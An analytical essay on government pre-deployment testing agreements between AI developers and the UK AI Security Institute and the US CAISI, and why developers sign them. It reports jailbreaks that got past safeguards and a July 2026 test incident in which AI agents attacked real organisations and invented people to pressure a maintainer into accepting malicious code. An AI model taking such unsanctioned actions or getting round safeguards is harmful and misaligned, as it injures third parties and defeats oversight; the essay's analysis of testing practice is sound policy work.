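# Government Pre-Deployment Testing Agreements as an Incentive for AI Developers to Cooperate

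## What government pre-deployment testing is and who has agreed to it

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model by an outside body before its developer releases it to the public. Private firms and nonprofits do some of this work, as do two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a small center in the US Department of Commerce that was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both government bodies test models from frontier developers, which are companies whose AI models are at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

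The developers take part voluntarily, under contracts or memoranda known as testing agreements. No British or US federal statute requires a company to hand over an unreleased model, and neither country's testing body can block a release. Taking part requires a developer's engineers to support the testers, often in the busy weeks before a launch, and lets government staff probe a product that competitors have not seen, sometimes with its protections switched off. People disagree about why companies accept this, what they get for it and whether governments could ask for more in exchange, partly because so few of the agreements are public.

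### The British institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. That November, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's job was to test advanced models, do research and keep policymakers informed. The department stated in the founding paper that the institute would not be a regulator.

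The summit also produced the first international understanding on government testing. On 2 November 2023 a group of governments, including the UK and the US, met ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The British chair's statement recorded a shared view that governments have a role in testing the next generation of models before and after release. The statement is a summary, not a contract, though people often remember it as a promise of early access. It lists no models, sets no timetable and doesn't describe the access testers would get. A company could endorse it and later decline to share a particular model without breaking any term.

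In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, which left the initials unchanged. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its research on loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

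### The American center

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement science and technical standards. President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, but the institute remained. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick converted it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name but keeping much of the work. The headline of his statement called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" (US Department of Commerce, *AI Safety Institute* tag). According to NIST (2025), CAISI would stay within NIST and be industry's main contact in the US government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI systems.

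In 2026 the center was renamed again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center's own page gives no date for the change, but it almost certainly happened between 29 September and 8 November 2026, and probably early in that period. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in official communications, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By the afternoon of 30 September, NIST had retitled its general topic page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (2017), which keeps its original publication date. An Associated Press story of 8 November, which ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),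 used the name CAISSI and said the center had used the old name "until recently".

The mandate barely changed with the new name. The opening lines of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeat the 2025 description nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also assesses foreign systems, including the possibility that they contain backdoors. Unusually for a testing body, CAISSI is also to represent American interests abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which means it defends the interests of companies whose models it examines.

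That mandate does not let the center license a model or block its release. Neither does Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which asks developers for early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. According to The Washington Times (2026), the order expressly rules out being read as a licensing or clearance requirement. The center also has no founding statute. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a similar center at NIST under another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Other parts of the government can pressure developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That power did not come from a testing agreement, but a developer deciding whether to cooperate may not clearly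 separate the two.

The British and American bodies have worked together since April 2024, when their governments signed a partnership on AI safety testing, and they tested models jointly later that year. In September 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them. About two weeks later, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request that developers withhold unreleased models from the British. The Straits Times relayed the story in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph rather than any official statement.

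### How a test runs

Neither government has published a full testing procedure, but official descriptions and the reports the two institutes issued on their joint tests in late 2024 outline it.

A test begins when the developer tells the testing body that a new model is coming and roughly when it plans to release it. Under a voluntary arrangement the developer has considerable control at this stage, since it knows what it is building and the government may not. The American agreements of 2024 covered "major new models", but the public description leaves open who decides whether a model is major and whether an upgrade to an existing product counts. Timing matters as much as coverage. In their joint reports, the two institutes cautioned that their time and resources had been limited, and that more time could have widened the findings.

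Testers usually query the model remotely, through a programming interface, while the model stays on the company's machines. What they can learn depends on which version they get. Released models have safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. If a tester asks such a model how to make a pathogen more transmissible and it refuses, the tester learns something about the refusal but very little about what the model knows. A version without the refusals lets the tester measure capability. To find out how easily an attacker could get round the safeguards, the tester needs a version with them in place, ideally as they will be on release day. A thorough evaluation therefore needs at least two versions of the model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security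 Testing* says that developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. This is the government's own account and gives no number, and "frequently" implies that some developers don't do this, or don't do it every time.

This kind of access is hard to get any other way. Anyone can subscribe to a released model and test it for weaknesses, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model or a copy with its refusals removed.

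The testers then look for particular dangers. In the United States the stated focus is on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. UK AISI covers similar ground and adds loss of control, for instance whether a model can deceive the people supervising it or copy itself to other machines. The British institute set out four methods in its 2024 paper on evaluations:

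- automated question sets, which are cheap and can cover a wide field;
- red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model or try to draw harmful help out of it;
- uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model's help and without it;
- agent evaluations, in which the model works through a long task with software tools, such as breaking into a test network.

Each method measures something slightly different. Uplift studies exist because a model may answer hundreds of virology questions correctly and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. These studies are slow and need human volunteers. American practice is still developing, and NIST has asked for public comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift. Testers also need something to compare results with. In their first joint test, the two institutes ran the same tasks on an upgraded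 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the earlier version and two OpenAI models, to see whether the upgrade offered capabilities that people could not already get elsewhere.

Some of the testing is secret. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may need questions whose answers a government does not want to reveal, even to the developer. CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations, but its agreements also support testing in classified environments, and NIST states that evaluators from across government may take part. Many of them give feedback through the center's TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies. Most likely, the center is the developers' point of contact, and agencies with the necessary secrets, such as the Departments of Defense and Energy, contribute the parts of a test that a standards agency could not run alone.

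Finally, the testers report to the developer. When the American institute announced the 2024 agreements, it said it planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. A report may describe a weakness in a filter precisely enough for engineers to repair it, or may only record that the model is better at some dangerous task than its predecessor. The developer is then free to fix the problem, add another filter, postpone the launch or release the model as it stands. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". The tests have no pass mark, and UK AISI does not certify models as safe.

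The public may not hear about the test. Developers often mention government testing in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, but they choose what to include. The Associated Press found in November 2026 that the American center had stopped publishing its own research.

### The agreements and what is known of their terms

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced the first formal testing agreements, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. NIST published a press release but not the agreements themselves. The Congressional Research Service observes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include some frontier developers.

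The center later renegotiated both agreements. NIST announced this in May 2026, referring only to "previously announced partnerships", but MeriTalk, a news site covering federal technology, identifies the companies as Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST says the agreements had to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy document. The White House published that plan in July 2025, so the renegotiation must have ended between then and 5 May 2026. It is unknown which clauses changed. The changes may have concerned vocabulary and priorities, or something more important, such as the timing of access or the confidentiality of results.

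On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research. NIST said they leave room for quick changes as the technology advances. It also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not separate testing before release from testing afterwards, or break the total down by company, so the figure cannot be used as a count of pre-deployment tests.

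The UK government has signed public memoranda of understanding with individual companies, but they cover much more than testing. The one with Anthropic, from February 2025, is largely about using AI in public services, with a passage on cooperation with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks. OpenAI's, from July 2025, covers data centres and economic growth and includes a programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed a wider partnership with the government and a research memorandum with UK AISI that provides for shared access to its models, data and ideas. These documents are voluntary and not legally binding. They read as statements of intent, and practical details, such as how many days testers get and which version of a model they see, have to be settled elsewhere.

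British testing also began before the memoranda. Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, eight months before the company signed any document that the public can read. Google DeepMind says it has worked with the institute since the institute was founded in 2023. The table below therefore gives the date each arrangement became public, which was sometimes after the work had begun.

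| Date | Developer | Government side | Arrangement | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI | UK, US and other governments at Bletchley | Chair's statement on testing before and after release | Yes |
| 29 August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | US AI Safety Institute | Testing agreements | No, press release only |
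| February 2025 | Anthropic | UK government | Memorandum that includes work with UK AISI | Yes |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | UK government | Memorandum that includes information-sharing with UK AISI | Yes |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | UK government and UK AISI | Wider partnership and a research memorandum | In part |
| Between July 2025 and May 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | CAISI | Renegotiated testing agreements | No |
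| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | CAISI | Testing agreements | No, press release only |

Meta endorsed the Bletchley statement but does not appear in either American announcement. The center also signs agreements that do not concern a developer's models. NIST lists a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, and a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit.

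The published British texts are vaguer than the American contracts, which presumably specify who hands over what and when but are not public. The White House also finalised a newer framework for early access under Executive Order 14409 in August 2026, but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Claims about what developers have promised therefore rest on press releases, the companies' own accounts and reporting based on unnamed officials, which are not equally reliable.

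### When a benefit gives a holdout a reason to join

A government can also test a model without anyone's agreement once its developer has published it. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models that anyone could download. This affects what an agreement can offer. Suppose that joining gives a developer a benefit worth B and imposes a burden of C, and that a developer that stays out still gets part of the benefit, worth S. Joining is worthwhile only if B minus S is greater than C. When NIST publishes an evaluation guide, every company can read it, so S equals B and a holdout (a developer that has been asked to join and has not done so) gains nothing by signing, however good the guide is. A benefit draws in a holdout only if it is exclusive, meaning that non-participants cannot get it. Governments have three candidates to offer: findings about the developer's own model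 before release; expertise from government specialists, some of whom hold classified knowledge that no company can hire; and legitimacy with customers, the public and officials for having submitted to an outside test. Non-participants may still get some of these benefits. A private evaluator might find the same flaw, the specialists may publish their methods, and a reputation for responsible testing can spread across a whole industry, including to firms that never handed over a model.

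## The view that developers sign because the tests are useful

The simplest reason for a developer to sign a testing agreement is that it wants skilled testers to find weaknesses in its product while there is still time to fix them. The two companies with the longest record of cooperation both describe testing this way. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the government teams' work "has materially improved the security of our systems". In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, 12 September, OpenAI credits outside experts with catching problems that it "might otherwise miss".

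The testers agree that the work is useful to developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers secure their systems. The institute published that note alongside the companies' posts, so the accounts are not independent, and the institute and the companies all had reason to present the work as a success.

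Informing the government and helping the developer call for different tests. Measuring a model's dangerous capabilities mostly informs the government, since the developer has usually run similar tests itself. Testing the safeguards helps the developer, because a successful attack reveals a flaw its engineers can fix. Nearly all the public evidence that developers benefit comes from safeguard testing.

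### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and Anthropic received the findings before the launch. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives the length of the testing only as a "limited period". The cyber results were unremarkable. The model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, and 36% of the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, against 29% for the best rival. The American biology tests produced a less obvious result. The model alone usually scored well below human experts on research questions, but it sometimes beat them when it had access to specialist biology software. The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings.

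The American testers tried public jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most of them got past Anthropic's safeguards. The British testers added jailbreaks of their own and routinely got past the safeguards too. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. Anthropic could have learned most of this by trying the public jailbreaks itself.

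The second joint test, of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, was again short. According to NIST's *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), the early version given to the institutes lacked some of the protections planned for release and had trouble using software tools, so the testers spent part of their time working around its faults. The model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges with ten tries at each, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the easier of two levels of British tasks, it scored 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model. The institutes warned against taking the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release.

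Neither company is publicly known to have changed its product because of these tests, and the testers probably learned more from them than the developers did.

### The flaws found in 2025

The companies' accounts from September 2025 are much stronger evidence, because they describe months of work on safeguards and name the repairs.

From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse by trying to get past them. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off selected defences so that testers could probe the others one at a time. The two teams met roughly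 weekly. Each time UK AISI found a way past the protections, OpenAI strengthened them and the testing resumed.

The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected faults in how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the smaller models that flag harmful content. OpenAI says its other testing campaigns on the same biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours. If the British testers found a dozen further problems, they added something that a rich company's own effort had not produced.

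The number should be discounted somewhat, though. OpenAI points out that real attackers would have neither the monitors' reasoning nor an account the company had agreed not to ban, so outsiders would have struggled to find some of these flaws. UK AISI judged that the full system became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they succeeded.

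CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team learn how the system worked, and then attacked the released product. In July it found two previously unknown flaws. Under some conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. This is the clearest case on record of a government tester finding a serious flaw that a company then fixed, but CAISI found it after release, in a product that any paying customer could examine. The government's advantage came more from its staff's skill and head start than from exclusive access.

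Anthropic gave both bodies several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models against jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers received models with protection at every level from none to full, along with design documents, lists of known weaknesses and live scores from the filters. The teams were in touch daily during critical phases. The testers found several kinds of weakness, some before deployment and some after, and Anthropic repaired them or used them to improve its detection. Of all published government findings, the one that led to the largest engineering change was a jailbreak the testers developed that worked across many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic responded by rebuilding the architecture of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, rather than blocking only that method.

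Safeguards did improve over this period. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* documents vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, but the expert effort needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. It is unclear how much of that rise was due to government testing, since developers were also investing heavily in their own safeguards.

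OpenAI found that continuing collaborations can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". So testing a model before its release may not be what developers value most. They want skilled testers to spend months attacking their defences, while governments want to see unreleased models so that they know what is coming. A testing body with few staff may have to choose between the two.

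### Results in the system cards of 2026

Developers' system cards now report government test results alongside results from private testers. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI gave both CAISI and UK AISI a version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer requests.

| Area | Government testers | Private testers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | CAISI, with other US agencies: no broad increase in dangerous capability over a version of GPT-5 without refusals | SecureBio, a nonprofit, over eight days: above every human expert score on its knowledge tests |
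| Skill at cyber-attacks | UK AISI: solved 90.5% of expert tasks within five tries (GPT-5.4: 71.4%, with overlapping margins of error). CAISI: marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex in its experts' hands-on probing | Irregular, a security firm: solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios (GPT-5.4: 5) |
| Cyber safeguards | UK AISI: one jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied | Outside red-teamers: final launch version blocked every serious jailbreak they had found and verified |

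The capability results did not change OpenAI's own assessment, which placed GPT-5.5 in the same cyber risk category as its two predecessors. But OpenAI updated its protections several times in response to the jailbreak that UK AISI's experts developed in six hours. A configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied then prevented the institute from checking whether the final repairs worked, and the company released the model without that confirmation. A developer that valued the test mainly as a safety check would presumably have wanted the confirmation, while one that valued it as a way to find bugs already had the results it needed.

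UK AISI tested early versions of Claude Opus 5 on three simulated networks in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reproduces the institute's findings word for word. The model completed an attack on a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. On a better defended network, it got one step further than any earlier model but stopped just short of the end. It failed to complete an attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI concluded that Opus 5 performed about as well on these tests as Mythos 5, the more restricted model that Anthropic considered its strongest at hacking. In its own summary, which also draws on other tests, Anthropic rated Opus 5 below Mythos 5, and well below it at exploiting software flaws. Both judgements can be right because the tests measure different things. Still, a second opinion that differs from the developer's is more useful to an outside reader,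 and perhaps to the developer, than one that confirms it.

### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

One of the most consequential findings of 2026 came from a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times on seven models between 25 and 28 July. To see the most the models could do, the testers gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

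In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute shut down the runs within about an hour of its first alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. It could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

UK AISI partly blamed its own practices. It had not reconsidered open internet access as models grew more capable, it did not monitor the exercise live, and errors in some task instructions made the challenge look unsolvable by the intended route. Private testing had failed in similar ways. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models compromised three organisations' systems during tests run with Irregular, after a misunderstanding left the test environment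 online. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into a real website during a test with the same firm.

Developers learned things from these events that ordinary test scores had not shown. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to weak security around the tests and partly to faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. When it resumed them, it asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to use sealed environments by default, tasks that the model can actually solve, explicit limits in the instructions and live monitoring. So by August 2026 a developer was setting conditions for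 its testers, presumably including government ones. In September, following the summer's disclosures, Anthropic raised its overall rating of its models' alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

A developer considering another agreement might draw the opposite lesson. Its model had made headlines for attacking strangers under conditions that the tester had chosen and no customer would encounter. The test that produced a valuable finding also brought the developer bad publicity.

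### Knowledge that a company cannot hire

Some tests require secret information that a company cannot buy, even if it can hire good hackers and biologists. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, since US law treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. A developer without special authorisation therefore cannot hold a realistic set of test questions, and its staff may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous or nonsense.

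Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile, and with the department's laboratories to build a classifier that picks out worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reported that the company was already running the classifier on conversations with Claude and that early data suggested it worked well. Anthropic described the work as combining the government's knowledge of the subject with industry's technical skill. The classifier is more useful to a developer than a test score because it turns knowledge that officials cannot share into a tool the company can run every day.

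The government's advantage in cyber and biology is harder to see from outside. For the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. They know how real attackers work, which can't be learned from a benchmark score. For GPT-5.5, CAISI and other agencies tested whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. NIST's TRAINS Taskforce exists to bring in this sort of help, and NIST lists the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security among the bodies CAISI works with to develop its tests.

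Secrecy also limits what the developer gets from testing. Officials who cannot reveal a question may be unable to explain which answer worried them. The published GPT-5.5 biology result is one sentence reporting no broad increase in capability, though OpenAI may have received more in private. A company that receives only the verdict of a secret test cannot check it, and the verdict is more useful for reassurance than for working out what to fix.

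Developers do say they value this knowledge. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* holds that testing the most advanced systems takes expertise, resources and access that "no state can fully replicate". But OpenAI was arguing for a single federal regime in place of separate state ones, so it was comparing the federal government with the governments of California and New York, not with a private testing firm.

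The NNSA work also weakens the link between secret knowledge and testing agreements. Anthropic describes a partnership with the nuclear agency itself, which suggests that a developer can get such expertise without an agreement with CAISI. Anthropic also said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that any AI developer could build something similar with the NNSA. Other companies would still need the NNSA's cooperation, but they might not need CAISI's.

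### Whether a finding has changed a release

No developer has publicly attributed a delayed or cancelled launch to a government test, though one might expect at least one launch to have waited for the findings if they were indispensable. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safeguards that both institutes could get past, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with its last fixes unchecked. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after UK AISI had found, according to the trade site Forkast, that the model could carry out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulated environments.

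All the documented effects of the tests are on safeguards, but the tests may also have influenced launch decisions. A company could postpone a launch by a week without saying why, and a finding that leads to a better filter may make a launch acceptable.

Two events in 2026 kept Anthropic models from the public, and neither followed from a published government test result. In April, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the large jump in the model's capabilities. UK AISI also tested the model and published its cyber results that month, but Anthropic presented the decision as its own.

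In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launching them, when the US government restricted foreign access. The trigger was a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several technology companies had raised concerns with the White House, and that some people familiar with the matter considered a message from Amazon's chief executive the most influential. Federal agencies had already been experimenting with Mythos before the release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026), and the administration had had access for several weeks.

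That counts against the claim that early government testing protects a developer from surprises. Amazon got past the safeguards on Fable 5, but the agencies may have been studying the less protected Mythos, which could explain why they missed the problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises the government expanded early access to the company's models and to "the safeguards that accompany them", which suggests that earlier access to the safeguards was more limited.

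CAISI became useful once the crisis had begun. Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The administration lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June. CAISI's endorsement probably counted for more with the officials who had imposed the restrictions than a private firm's would have, but this benefit came from CAISI's standing rather than from its ability to find bugs.

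### What private evaluators can supply

A private evaluator who finds the same flaw raises S, the part of the benefit that a developer gets without signing. By 2026, developers could buy a good deal of such testing. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio and Irregular covered the same two subjects as the governments, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, covered another. For Opus 5, Anthropic's contracted testers attacked the cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the sample tasks, by a method that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan also failed. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay or invite independent researchers to report jailbreaks. Anthropic considers these bounty schemes good at producing many varied reports, and specialist teams better at finding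 subtle flaws that take deep knowledge of the system, though such teams can also be private.

Governments used to have better access to models than private testers did, but that advantage is shrinking. In their joint tests of 2024, the government institutes had only a limited period with a model before its launch. After the July incidents, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an initial eight weeks to investigate, which the two can agree to extend. METR may read records from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, also planned to have METR independently review its own incident.

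Outside classified subjects, other testers with enough money and access could provide most of what the governments have publicly delivered. The best counter-evidence is the dozen reports UK AISI sent OpenAI in 2025, in addition to thousands of hours of other testing. Skilled attackers of AI systems are scarce and AISI employs some of the best, but a rival with enough money could erode that advantage by hiring its own. Classified knowledge, the legal authority to use it, and independence from the developer's money are harder to copy, though independence matters more to those who read the results than to the engineers who fix the bugs.

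Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 fits this reading. The company did not give the model to UK AISI beforehand, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. American testers did get access. Anthropic has not explained the decision. Pressure from the White House, which had wanted its own review to come first, may explain it better than any judgement about the quality of British testing. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the company gave up the institute's help during the weeks when safeguards can still change before launch.

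### What developers can get without signing

Both governments publish methods that anyone can use. UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The American institute ran the o1 hacking tests on Cybench, a public set of challenges from Stanford University researchers, and explained how its agents worked and how it scored them. A developer could repeat much of that test on its own model without ever speaking to either government. NIST also publishes research on evaluation, including work on models that cheat in tests.

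The participating companies also share some of the benefit with competitors. Their September 2025 posts describe the kinds of weakness the testers found and the kinds of access that made testing productive. OpenAI says one advantage of the collaboration is that governments can develop good practice for the whole industry, and a competitor can wait for that guidance without taking part in the testing.

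A developer that doesn't sign still misses the findings about its own model. It can run tests with Inspect, but someone has to know which attack to try next, and the developer can't learn from a general warning about a type of weakness whether its own filter has it. The loss is greatest for a developer with a small security team that can't afford the best private evaluators. It is smaller for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which can afford them and whose models governments most want to test.

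## The view that developers sign for public and political standing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could buy much of this testing from private firms, yet all three have agreements with both governments. One explanation is that they want legitimacy. A developer has a stake in the results of its own tests, and a private evaluator may depend on the developer for income. A government testing body has neither problem, so its involvement may reassure people who distrust the other results a company reports. If legitimacy is the main reason developers sign, a test that finds nothing new can still be worth their engineers' time.

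Several different groups can grant this standing, and a developer may care about some of them much more than others.

### Trust among customers and the public

Developers mostly present government testing to the public through their system cards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published some unwelcome results in them, including the jailbreak that UK AISI found for GPT-5.5. This is evidence against the idea that they treat the tests purely as advertising, although readers cannot tell what they left out.

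Anthropic came closest to using a government test as an endorsement when it announced the return of Fable 5 and cited CAISI's favourable view of its safeguards. The company needed to persuade customers that the product was safe and would stay available, and its own opinion of the safeguards would not have been enough.

Companies also use the tests in political arguments. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of proposals for federal law, cites evaluations with CAISI and the partnership with UK AISI as evidence that parts of a safety system already exist. The paper implies that developers are cooperating and that Congress should build on their current practices.

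It is harder to show that customers care. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* argues that wider trust in the objectivity of test results requires independent assessment. That is plausible, but system cards are long technical documents that most ChatGPT users will never open. Corporate buyers, journalists and officials are more likely to read them, and may pass on a simplified version of what they find.

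### Standing with officials

Governments also buy AI systems. OpenAI has proposed that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, and stop buying products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. If adopted, the proposal would make a government test nearly a requirement for federal sales, and developers that already had agreements would have a head start.

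Officials also have growing reasons to want reassurance about the models they use. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. A CAISI evaluation would help an official who had to vouch for that, even if it were not required. In Britain, Anthropic discusses both testing and possible government business under a single memorandum.

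A testing agreement can also simplify a company's dealings with Washington. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested in March 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute could be the main point of contact between the federal government and AI companies. Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave the renamed institute that role in June. OpenAI's suggestion may not have caused the decision, but it shows that at least one developer wanted this arrangement.

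This benefit has probably shrunk. Executive Order 14409 assigned the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Defense Department and two senior White House officials to design early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service does not list NIST, CAISI's parent agency, for that task, but does list it for a separate framework under which companies would disclose their models. A developer that wants good relations with the government on cyber risks therefore has to deal with several agencies. The Congressional Research Service also warns that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests.

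Influence over standards may last longer. CAISI's role, according to NIST, includes developing best practices, and state laws make those practices matter. California, for example, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their published safety frameworks. If CAISI settles on a way of measuring biological risk after months of work with OpenAI, other developers may later have to adopt it or explain their alternative. A company that takes part can show the testers early which methods are impractical, or which would be awkward for its own products. Developers that don't sign can still respond to NIST's public consultations, so they lose only some influence.

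### Credit towards legal duties

A more valuable reward would be an exemption from some other legal duty. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed that companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government should get relief from state AI rules, including liability protections. In an interview quoted by Insurance Journal, Lehane said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

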